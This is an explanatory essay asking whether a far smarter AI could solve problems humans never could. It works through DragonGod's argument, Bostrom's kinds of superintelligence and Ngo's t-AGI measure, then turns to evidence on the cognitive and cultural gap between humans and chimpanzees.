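# Could a much smarter AI solve problems that humans never will? The comparison with chimpanzees and humans

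## What does it mean to say that humans will never solve a problem?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. People who write about it often compare the gap between such a system and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, or ants. Taken seriously, this is a strong claim, because chimpanzees would never build a radio, even given another million years. A much smarter AI might likewise solve problems that humans never would, or it might only solve sooner what humans would have solved eventually.

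A pseudonymous writer, DragonGod, argued for the more modest view in two posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022. Human civilisation can fly, launch rockets and talk clearly across oceans, and chimpanzee society can do none of these things. DragonGod looked for useful things that an AI could do and humans never could, and found none. He accepted that the AI would be far ahead, with more working memory, better recall, greater speed and the ability to follow many trains of thought at once. It might finish in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries, but the humans would eventually finish too.

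DragonGod used computer science to illustrate a gap in ability that more time cannot close. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed amount of memory. No such machine can tell, for every string of brackets, whether each opening bracket has a partner, however long it runs, because deep enough nesting requires more memory than it has. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, can do it. This is a difference in kind, meaning that one machine can solve problems that the other could not solve in any amount of time. DragonGod thought that humans differ in kind from chimpanzees but that superintelligences would not differ in kind from humans, because human minds are already "universal" in a sense he admitted he could not define rigorously.

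The argument needs several conditions, most of which DragonGod put in footnotes. The problem solver is a whole civilisation, since no single person could build a rocket. Chimpanzees stay at roughly their present intelligence, because if they evolved far beyond it, they would no longer count as chimpanzees. Humans have until the end of the universe to solve the problem, but they must do it without developing human-level general AI.

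An empty list proves little by itself, because chimpanzees could not list human achievements either. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people may not be smart enough to name the problems that only a superintelligence could solve, though he allowed that nobody had tried very hard. DragonGod had met this kind of reply and distrusted it, because people can state plenty of problems that they cannot solve, and can store a description in a file if it is too long for anyone's working memory. He would therefore expect to find even the hopeless problems described somewhere. That is reasonable for familiar sorts of problems, but it assumes that human language can state every problem, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

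### Sooner, in practice, in principle

"Never" can mean more than one thing here, and some notation helps distinguish the meanings. Let S(X, t) be the set of problems that a civilisation X can solve within time t. Let H stand for humans, A for the AI, and T for all the time and resources that humans will ever have. Then S(H, ∞) is the set of problems that humans could solve with unlimited time and storage.

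| Claim | In words | In sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | The AI solves nothing that humans would not also solve, but it needs less time | S(A, T) ⊆ S(H, T), while for some shorter t the set S(A, t) contains problems missing from S(H, t) |
| Out of reach in practice | The AI solves a problem that humans could solve in principle, but for which they will never have the time or resources | Some p is in S(A, T) and in S(H, ∞), but not in S(H, T) |
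| Out of reach in principle | The AI solves a problem that humans could not solve even with unlimited time and storage | Some p is in S(A, T), but not in S(H, ∞) |

Only a problem out of reach in principle makes a difference in kind.

Suppose a computer takes a 40-digit number, the product of two 20-digit primes, and finds the primes in about a second. Nobody would attempt this by hand, but people could do it by using long division to try every divisor up to the square root, about 10^20 of them. At ten minutes per division, with eight billion people dividing round the clock, the search would take at most about 240,000 years, which is less time than *Homo sapiens* has existed. So the computer only solves the problem sooner than people could. For an 80-digit product of two 40-digit primes, the same search would take more than 10^25 years, and the last stars would go out long before it finished.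 That is out of reach in practice for people using pencils and this method, though still possible in principle, since every step is school arithmetic. These times are for trying every divisor, and mathematicians know much faster ways to factor a number. Any estimate of how long a civilisation would need assumes the methods it has today.

DragonGod sometimes writes about what humans can't solve in practice and sometimes about what they can't solve in principle. His time limit, the lifetime of the universe, is a practical one. One reader raised the case of an AI that needs a good part of that lifetime to solve a very large instance of some problem, while slower humans run out of time. DragonGod conceded that the AI was more powerful by his definition, but said that it still struck him as merely more efficient, and he cared about a difference in kind. He had included the time limit to rule out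 success by chance, as when monkeys type Shakespeare by accident.

Those monkeys are a real difficulty for any definition that contains unlimited time. Random typing, given for ever, produces the plans of a working rocket, and chimpanzees can type. They cannot tell the plans from the rubbish around them. So a problem should count as solved only if the solver can recognise the answer. This has a consequence for humans. If a problem has a finite written answer that people could check step by step, then it lies within their reach in principle, because they could go through all possible texts in order of length until one passed. A problem out of reach in principle has to be one whose answer people could not check, or one that they could not even state. (The philosopher Colin McGinn's term "cognitive closure" covers one way this could happen, where a mind cannot form the concepts it would need.)

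### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the best-known account of the ways an intellect can be superior. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. The simplest case is a simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

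A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any present system. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them at any one time. But in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to this chapter, Phil Goetz reported that by his count significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as he guessed the number of scientists had grown. He blamed the way science is organised; others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Under either explanation, multiplying the population by a million would probably multiply discoveries by less than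 that.

Another kind is quality superintelligence, a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom means that its intelligence is at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. A 1998 *FAQ* on superintelligence similarly contrasts "weak" and "strong" superintelligence, using a dog as the example. Speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not make it equivalent to a human one.

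Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with animals, so his definition cannot also be evidence that the comparison holds between a superintelligence and humans. He argues separately that some talents depend on specialised circuitry, because people with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other respects. There may therefore be talents whose circuitry no human has. This argument is suggestive, but it does not establish a difference in kind, because someone with amusia could presumably still identify a tune, more slowly, by comparing written scores note by note.

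Bostrom thinks that quality superintelligence could solve problems that are "for all practical purposes" beyond what mere speed or numbers could manage directly. He has in mind problems with many interdependent parts and no separately verifiable steps, which a large workforce cannot divide up. Some scientific breakthroughs or strategic thinking might be like this, and he speculates that philosophy has moved so slowly because the human cortex is ill-suited to it. In a note, however, he grants that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation that these systems could, so his claim is about what is out of reach in practice. DragonGod also denies this weaker claim, at least for useful problems, but Bostrom does not commit himself to the difference in kind that troubled DragonGod most.

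### Building the solver

Bostrom also distinguishes direct reach, which is what a system can do itself, from indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building another system. Any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so they all have the same indirect reach. Humans have it too if they can ever build a superintelligence.

Suppose that humans can build the AI. Unless the definition of "solve" rules it out, humans then solve whatever the AI solves by building it, so S(A, T) lies inside S(H, T) by definition. It follows that no AI humans can build could ever solve a problem that humans can't, however much smarter than people it was. This answer to DragonGod's question is true, but it doesn't show how human minds compare with other possible minds.

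By the same reasoning, apes reached the Moon, because the apes from which humans and chimpanzees both descend had descendants who, about six million years later, built the rockets. DragonGod rules this out for chimpanzees by holding their intelligence fixed, and his ban on general AI is the corresponding condition for humans. The ban is therefore fair, but a fair comparison needs two more conditions that he didn't state. It must also exclude humans who redesign their own brains by genetic engineering, and the AI must solve the problem itself, without designing a smarter successor to do it.

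In practice, people can still try to solve such problems by building a smarter machine. According to the Santa Fe Institute, David Wolpert's 2022 essay "A sliver of reality" ends by suggesting that people might escape the limits of their understanding by building a "hyper-computer" to investigate what lies beyond them. That may be a good plan, but it wouldn't change which problems the builders could solve without the machine.

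### Which tools count as human?

Excluding AI from the tools humans may use can look arbitrary when so many other aids are allowed. Wolpert counts language, mathematics and science as prostheses for the mind. Bostrom, in his answer to the 2009 question of the online magazine Edge, listed notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software among the external aids that boost people's effective intelligence. Without any of these, humans would not reach orbit, and the contrast with chimpanzees that started the argument would disappear. But if paper and spreadsheets are allowed, it is unclear why other programs, including neural networks, should not be.

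DragonGod's rule lets people use any AI short of human-level general AI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems by performance and breadth, gives an idea of what that includes. It classes calculators and compilers as not AI. It places the chess computer Deep Blue at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, and it places AlphaZero, a later game-playing program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, above every human. All three work only in narrow fields, so the rule permits them, and whatever AlphaFold works out counts as something humans worked out. That seems too generous, because biologists did not program AlphaFold with a method they already knew. Crediting them with its predictions allows indirect reach again within narrow fields.

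A better test is where the method came from. A tool's solution counts as a human one if people devised the method it follows, so that it saves them only time and storage, but not if the tool found the method itself. Pencils, calculators and ordinary programs pass this test. Deep Blue more or less passes too, because its engineers designed both its search procedure and its way of scoring positions. AlphaZero fails because it learned to score positions by playing against itself, and AlphaFold and today's language models also fail. People did write AlphaZero's learning procedure, but if that were enough, humans would count as solving whatever their machines solve, which is the one-line answer again.

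Morris and colleagues would sort the cases differently. They hold that definitions of general AI should look at capabilities and ignore processes, which makes sense for tracking progress. But we have to look at the process to decide whose mind did the work, and that leaves some borderline cases, such as a chess program that combines a hand-written search with a learned scoring function.

A thought experiment from the comments on *Superintelligence 5* shows why it matters where a method comes from. A monkey is given a ridiculously fast universal computer, with nearly no limits on speed or storage. The monkey wants bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them, so it is no better off. People with the same machine would do better because they could think of some programs worth running. A tool therefore changes the comparison between minds if it comes up with programs, but not if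 it only runs them.

### Ngo's measure

Even with the tools settled, nobody can watch a civilisation forever to check that it never solves a problem. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes a comparison that people could run. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, and Richard Ngo replaces that single threshold with a scale. A t-AGI does better at most kinds of mental work than most experts who have only time t for each task. A one-second AGI beats them at recognising objects and answering trivia questions, a one-hour AGI at exam papers and most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI at writing large pieces of software or making new scientific discoveries. For systems beyond the human level, Ngo adds a number of people, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work on the task together for time t. He typically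 thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

This turns the vague question into a set of experiments. In each, n people with pencils and ordinary computers work on a problem for a time t, and we compare their results with the AI's. We then give them more time or add people. If the AI's lead shrinks steadily as t grows, that is evidence that the AI only solves the problem sooner. If the people stop improving well short of the AI's result, they probably lack something other than time.

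Ngo ends his scale at one year because longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, almost always break down into subtasks that do not require the full context. Bostrom's candidates for quality superintelligence are problems that do not break down this way. A one-year contest could be misleading for these problems, since people might lose every such contest and still solve the problem in fifty years.

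The measure cannot express the claim that humans will never solve a problem. If an AI beats all of humanity at a year's work, humanity may still catch up in the second year. A (t, n) comparison sets the AI against S(H, t) for some t that the experimenter has picked, whereas a problem out of reach in principle is missing from S(H, t) for every t. Nobody could run the test with t set to the lifetime of the universe. Ngo intended the time limit to work this way. A commenter had argued that the physicist Ed Witten could pose questions in string theory that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could not answer at all. Ngo countered that an AI could pose questions that no human could answer in one second. The commenter called the time limit cheating, and Ngo replied that it was the whole point, because he was comparing what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a bounded time.

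The commenter also remarked that if GPT-4 could not answer such a question in five minutes, it probably could not answer it in a thousand years. This claim about "never" rested on a view of what kind of system GPT-4 was, since nobody had waited a thousand years to check. Claims that humans will never solve a problem need the same sort of support. No run of failures, however long, can establish such a claim without some account of what humans are missing, and a single human solution would refute it. Nobody has watched chimpanzees for a billion years, so the confidence that they will never launch a rocket also rests on beliefs about what they lack, which might be a way of thinking or a culture that builds up skills from one generation to the next.

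## Why can humans do things that chimpanzees cannot?

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ in degree and not in kind. He still called the difference enormous, in a passage that the psychologist Derek Penn quotes in *why are we so odd?* (2011). Darwin thought it would remain immense even if people had civilised an ape as thoroughly as they had turned wolves into dogs. His point about degree was that human mental abilities must have developed in small steps from something their ancestors had.

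Even if Darwin is right about this, chimpanzees might never be able to launch a rocket, however long they had. Darwin compared minds, whereas the claim about rockets concerns what whole societies can eventually do. A small difference between minds might make an unlimited difference between societies, depending on what chimpanzees lack.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Many animals notice relations between things they can see, for instance that two objects look the same, but humans can also see that two relations are alike even when the things they connect look nothing alike. Preschool children, for example, understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Analogies and maps depend on this ability, as do explanations based on unseen causes, such as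 physical forces or other people's beliefs. If animals lack it, that one difference would help explain why they also lack language, science and much else.

Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. The experimenter shows the animal a pair of objects. If they are identical (AA), the animal must choose another identical pair (BB) over a mismatched one (CD). If they are different (EF), it must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have succeeded at some version of this test. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed without any concept of sameness, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the first.

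Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, is log₂ n bits for a display of n different icons and zero for a display of identical icons, however many there are. Sixteen different icons therefore have an entropy of 4 bits, while two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the matching task with sixteen icons in each display, and the experimenters then cut the samples to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the icons were identical but fell to chance when they differed, as one would expect if they were judging variety.

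This is good evidence about baboons but weaker evidence about apes, because chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed with only two objects in the sample. Penn and colleagues attribute the apes' success to a finer sensitivity to the same cue. That is possible, but the experiment that distinguished baboons from people does not distinguish apes from people.

Researchers taught a chimpanzee named Sarah to use plastic tokens as symbols. In 1981 she reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Later tests with geometric figures found that she was counting how many features changed between two figures and ignoring which ones, so she treated a change of colour and shape the same as a change of size and shading. By 2008 nobody had repeated the padlock result, with Sarah or any other animal.

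In another series, seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model and then searched the full-sized space for the real can. Six beat chance when each hiding place had a distinctive miniature. When the hiding places looked alike and only their position in the model could guide the search, two beat chance. Those two may have memorised the answers, because the four positions never changed. Children can use scale models by the age of three. Animals that cannot match a model to a room would be unlikely to recognise the plans for a rocket.

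*Darwin's mistake* drew many replies. In one, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), Thomas Suddendorf argued that the gap looks like a break only because all the closely related species have died out. He also thought it premature to attribute all the differences to one trait. Extinction could explain how a gradual process left such a wide gap, but it does not change what living chimpanzees can do. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the crucial difference as one of degree, in how closely a brain approximates a "physical symbol system", a machine that manipulates symbols according to rules about their structure.

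In two other replies, researchers questioned whether the difference lies in the brain at all. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, noted that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might get further. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found the evidence about animals convincing but asked whether external symbol systems, such as language, produce the gap. Penn and colleagues hold that language and culture cannot fully explain it. That is difficult to show by comparing apes with ordinary people, because people have been exposed to language since birth.

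### A larger primate brain

Anatomists have mostly found that human brains contain more of what other apes' brains contain, though one might expect some new kind of structure if humans had a wholly new kind of mind. The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives it about 86 billion neurons, against estimates of 28 billion for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla. The difference is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most responsible for reasoning and planning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives humans about 16 billion neurons there, while *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of about 8 billion for chimpanzees and 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans. Elephants have larger brains than humans and more neurons in total, but only 5.6 billion of those neurons are in the cortex.

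Primate brains follow regular rules as they get larger, and the human brain fits them. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel summed up her findings in the title of a paper, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012). *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel attributes that advantage to having more cortical neurons than any other species.

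Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but this is a difference of degree, and the number alone cannot explain why humans can do things that chimpanzees cannot. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three sets of human counts, with averages ranging from 10 to 21 billion, and in each set some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. Measurement error may explain some of that spread. Unless it explains most of it, two people who can both learn to read may differ by as much as an average human and an average chimpanzee.

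The organisation of the brain might matter more than the number of neurons. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats older measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. But Mariana Gabi and colleagues counted neurons and found that the share in the prefrontal region had not expanded in humans (*Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, Neuroscience News, 2016). According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, humans and other great apes have the same cortical layers and the same proportions of cell types, but humans have a greater number and variety of cortical areas. Differences in wiring could still be important, and cell counts would not show them.

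### Children and apes take the same tests

Behaviour is a more direct guide to what a brain can do. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not yet read or do arithmetic. They should have led by a similar margin on all the tasks if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special talent for learning from others.

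| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Comparing quantities after adding to them | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

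The results favour the social account. Without the last task in the table, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. That task had only three trials, but it is the closest to how children learn most of what they know.

The children also did better on physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as the noise task. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which is close to what Penn and colleagues propose. People designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, although the apes had grown up in close contact with humans and approached new objects and people more boldly than the children did. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were at the start of a long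 education, so we can learn little about adult humans from the tie on physical tasks.

Chimpanzees seemed to outperform human adults on one memory test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested three pairs of mother and young chimpanzees against nine university students, as Live Science reported in *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79 per cent right, and none of the students scored nearly as high.

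But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched him. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who did better than he had. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024), used these studies to correct his 2012 post, which had said the chimpanzees did better. Matsuzawa has also reported about 80 per cent accuracy with eight numerals, so Silberberg and Kearns's result with five may not show who would do better at the hardest level.

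Wider comparisons of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, mostly favour humans. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) estimates that chimpanzees can hold two items, give or take one, against about seven for human adults. That would put a chimpanzee level with a child of four or five. *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, written by researchers for The Conversation, reports higher numbers. In their task, chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Because the tasks differ, the size of the gap between species is uncertain. Ayumu's case also shows how much practice can distort such comparisons, and humans come to most tests with years of practice at following instructions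 and using symbols.

### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture is the process by which people improve skills and knowledge over generations, until they can make things, such as computers, that no individual could have invented alone. Someone finds a slightly better way to do something. Others learn it and keep using it after the inventor has died. Someone who has learned it then adds another improvement, which would never have occurred to a person starting from scratch.

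Faithful copying helps skills build up over generations. Some chimpanzees in the Congo region use a strong stick to dig a tunnel to an underground termite nest, then pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip and fish for termites with it. A young chimpanzee that learned only that sticks are useful at termite nests would have to reinvent the brush tip. If each generation has to reinvent most of what the last one knew, none gets far enough to add much.

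A simple model shows how a modest difference in copying could decide whether a culture keeps growing. Suppose a society has K skills. Each generation retains a fraction r of them, invents i skills from scratch, and derives b new skills from every skill it already has. The next generation then has

K′ = (r + b)K + i.

The number of skills levels off at i/(1 − r − b) if r + b is less than 1, and grows without limit if r + b is greater than 1. Suppose i is 1 and b is 0.03. A society that retains 90 per cent of its skills each generation (r = 0.9) levels off at about 14 skills. An otherwise identical society that retains 98 per cent (r = 0.98) eventually doubles its skills about every 70 generations, or every 1,750 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Nobody has measured these quantities for chimpanzees, and real skills don't come in countable units. But Darwin's gradual differences between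 minds could produce a difference in kind between societies in roughly this way.

Some researchers think that chimpanzees cannot copy techniques at all. According to the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, apes learn from one another where to look or what to handle, but each works out the technique for itself. If so, their culture could never contain anything beyond what a single ape can invent.

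van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that worked like a vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. About 75 balls lay around each box. In three months not one chimpanzee managed it, although in each group they once broke off the lid and ate the stored peanuts. The researchers then trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about twenty minutes, and let the others watch her. Over the next two months 14 of them learned the trick.

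All 14 learners had seen it done at least nine times, and the more often a chimpanzee had watched, the sooner it tended to learn. That counts against the hypothesis that apes never copy a skill they could not invent, though van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that the learners may have picked up only what to handle and where, and worked out the rest. The copying was also slow and inconsistent. One female, Renate, watched 406 successful turns but never succeeded herself. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, a 2023 study at the same sanctuary, found that four chimpanzees failed to learn toolmaking even from full demonstrations.

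*Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram et al., 2024) adds evidence from the wild. Young female chimpanzees leave home to breed, so they can carry skills as well as genes from one community to another. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*, the study used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities to trace contacts over the past 15,000 years, and compared these with a map of 15 ways of getting food. Behaviours that needed no tools showed no link with past migration, but those that needed a whole set of tools showed a clear one, as one would expect if chimpanzees seldom invent them and usually acquire them from neighbours.

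Communities that had both a toolset and its simpler parts also showed genetic signs of past contact, according to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. This suggests chimpanzees built the complex versions out of the simple ones. The evidence is a correlation, since sticks rot and leave no record of who used them first. If this interpretation is right, chimpanzees have cumulative culture, but it has not gone beyond a few tools used in sequence. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast still crack nuts with stones, as they did more than 4,000 years ago.

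It is unclear why chimpanzee culture stays at this level. Andrea Migliano, a senior author on the genetic study, points to strict hierarchies, little movement between groups and the lack of spoken language. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen says that humans are much more inclined to copy, and readily adopt behaviour that seems to serve no purpose. This could help culture grow, because learners often cannot tell which steps of a recipe matter. Some animals do have customs without practical use, and van Leeuwen et al. (2025) mention capuchin monkeys that put their fingers in one another's mouths as a social game. Van Leeuwen suspects that copying is not among the main causes of the gap between human and chimpanzee culture.

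### Humans without the right culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asks how well people with intact brains do in places their culture has not prepared them for. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took 129 men in two well-stocked ships to find a passage through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and all of them died. Inuit families had lived in the area for generations, hunting seals through the ice and dressing in skins. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered there half a century later, he learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and his crew made it through the passage.

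Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began to gather and grind it themselves. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha way of preparing it removes the danger, but the explorers did not follow it. Burke and Wills wasted away and died even though they ate their fill. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

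These men were as intelligent as the local people, who lived there comfortably. But they were weak or ill and had only months to find solutions that had taken the local people many generations, so we cannot infer from their deaths what a group of humans could work out in a few centuries. Groups can also lose skills. Henrich describes how the Inuit of north-western Greenland forgot how to build kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s, and relearned only when other Inuit arrived some forty years later. In the model's terms, the epidemic lowered r without changing anyone's brain.

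Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people had brains within today's range of sizes about 300,000 years ago, though the brains were less round than modern ones. Rounder brains like those of living people were common by about 35,000 years ago. Farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. For more than nine-tenths of their existence, humans had brains of roughly the modern size but no cities, mathematics or science. An observer of the first 200,000 years could easily have concluded that humans would never fly.

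A large human brain is not enough to produce rockets, and neither is contact with human culture. Herrmann's apes had lived with people for most of their lives, and Sarah had years of expert teaching, but none of them learned anything close to what an ordinary child learns by the age of five. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy suggest that a child who survived alone on a desert island would grow up with cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues disagree, and nobody can run the experiment. Even if Tomasello and Rakoczy are right, the child, unlike the ape, could have learned algebra if taught.

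The best explanation of the gap is therefore that human brains can sustain a growing culture. Humans might owe that to relational reasoning, better copying, language or some mixture of these, and experiments have not yet shown which. On any of these accounts, the premise is probably right that chimpanzees would never build a rocket at their present level of intelligence. But the difference in kind is between societies, and it could come from brains that differ only in degree, because one species crossed a threshold and the other did not. A superintelligence much further along the same scale would stand above humans in the same way only if there were another threshold that human culture has not already crossed.

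## Could a step as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans happen again?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that no threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans remains. He calls that difference "zero-to-one" because chimpanzees have none of something that humans have a great deal of. A species can take that step only once, and after that it can only add to what it has.

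Vinding finds two differences of this sort. Humans have symbolic language, so they can learn about things far outside their experience, such as the deep history of life or the limits on space travel. They also have cumulative technology. Apart from digesting food, a chimpanzee harvests no energy, while humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A smarter species could harvest more, but humans are already increasing the amount without becoming a new species. He thinks the same is true of science. People once had no physics for predicting the motions of the planets. Now they can predict them very accurately, so a better mind could only reduce the remaining error.

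Vinding attributes the leap to culture as much as to brains, since early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics if someone had taught them. He therefore doubts that a better "brain" in a single machine would produce another leap by itself. The simple model of how skills build up fits his view, because in that model a society's skills either level off or grow without limit. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post, also concluded that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and that the only remaining difference is speed.

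However, a culture might add skills forever and still miss some that a different kind of mind would find. Similarly, someone who counts 2, 4, 6 and so on will eventually pass any number you name but will never say 3. The physicist David Deutsch denies that human minds have gaps like this, but his reasons are separate from Vinding's.

### Understanding a greater mind

Vinding quotes two other writers in support. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have several sciences of mind, so they can understand a good deal about many possible minds, including some much more capable than their own. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a 1998 mailing-list post, similarly objects that the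 comparison with ants would imply "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind".

Ramez Naam considered an extreme case, a Matrioshka brain, which is a solar system turned into one computer. Physics would limit how much computing it could do with its star's energy, and its messages to other stars could travel no faster than light. Naam used game theory and evolutionary theory to predict that different patterns of information inside it would compete for its finite resources.

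No chimpanzee could give even a rough account like this of human society, so the comparison with goldfish fails. But describing a mind from outside, as Hanson and Naam do, is much easier than doing what it does. Anyone can learn roughly how a chess engine works and predict that it will beat them, without being able to find its moves. Similarly, people could know how much computing a Matrioshka brain does and have no idea what it has worked out.

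### A chimpanzee's version of the argument

Any ability can go from none to some only once, whether it is language or an ability that humans have never had. So although humans cannot acquire language a second time, they may still lack something else of similar importance. Vinding's examples are all things that humans have, and people would find it hard to name an ability they lack entirely.

A step that can happen only once can still be followed by very large improvements. A chimpanzee that could argue might say that its distant ancestors had no tools, whereas its own community digs into termite nests with one stick and fishes out the termites with another. It might conclude that, because the step from no tools to tools can happen only once, cleverer animals could only have better tools. This would be correct in the sense that a rocket is a tool, but it would give the other chimpanzees no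 idea of what better tools could do.

Vinding could reply that a chimpanzee able to argue about tools in general would already have the abstract thought that real chimpanzees lack. That is fair, but early humans could have made the same argument. Once people had language and had begun to improve on their ancestors' spears, they were past zero on both of Vinding's counts, though writing, mathematics and physics were still to come. Vinding includes all of these in one leap, which he says has unfolded gradually since the first humans and accelerated in recent centuries. If a single leap can run from the first words to particle accelerators, a mere extension of it could also be enormous. The blog New Savanna (2014) remarks that earlier breaks in human history are "most easily seen in retrospect", which is a reason to distrust any judgement that the last one is over.

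Vinding also points out that current theories work decently for most of the phenomena around us, which is better evidence than counting steps. If humans lacked some major ability, we might expect them to be unable to explain whole areas of nature, and there are few such areas. But a missing ability might instead show up as problems that people fail to solve even though they know all the relevant laws. Chemists, for example, know the laws that atoms obey and still cannot design a drug for every disease.

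### The least intelligent species that could start a civilisation

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge expected a change as radical as the one from animals to humans. He argued that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas humans can try things out in their heads, and machines would run such trials much faster. Vinge mainly describes a gain in speed. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky make the broader case that human intelligence is far below the highest level possible.

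In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". The blog Technically Exists (2018) explains this by timing. Evolution had been improving primate intelligence for about five million years when farming began, some 12,000 years ago, and it has had too little time to add much since. If a less intelligent ancestor had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so, and its descendants thinking about superintelligence today would be about as intelligent as that ancestor.

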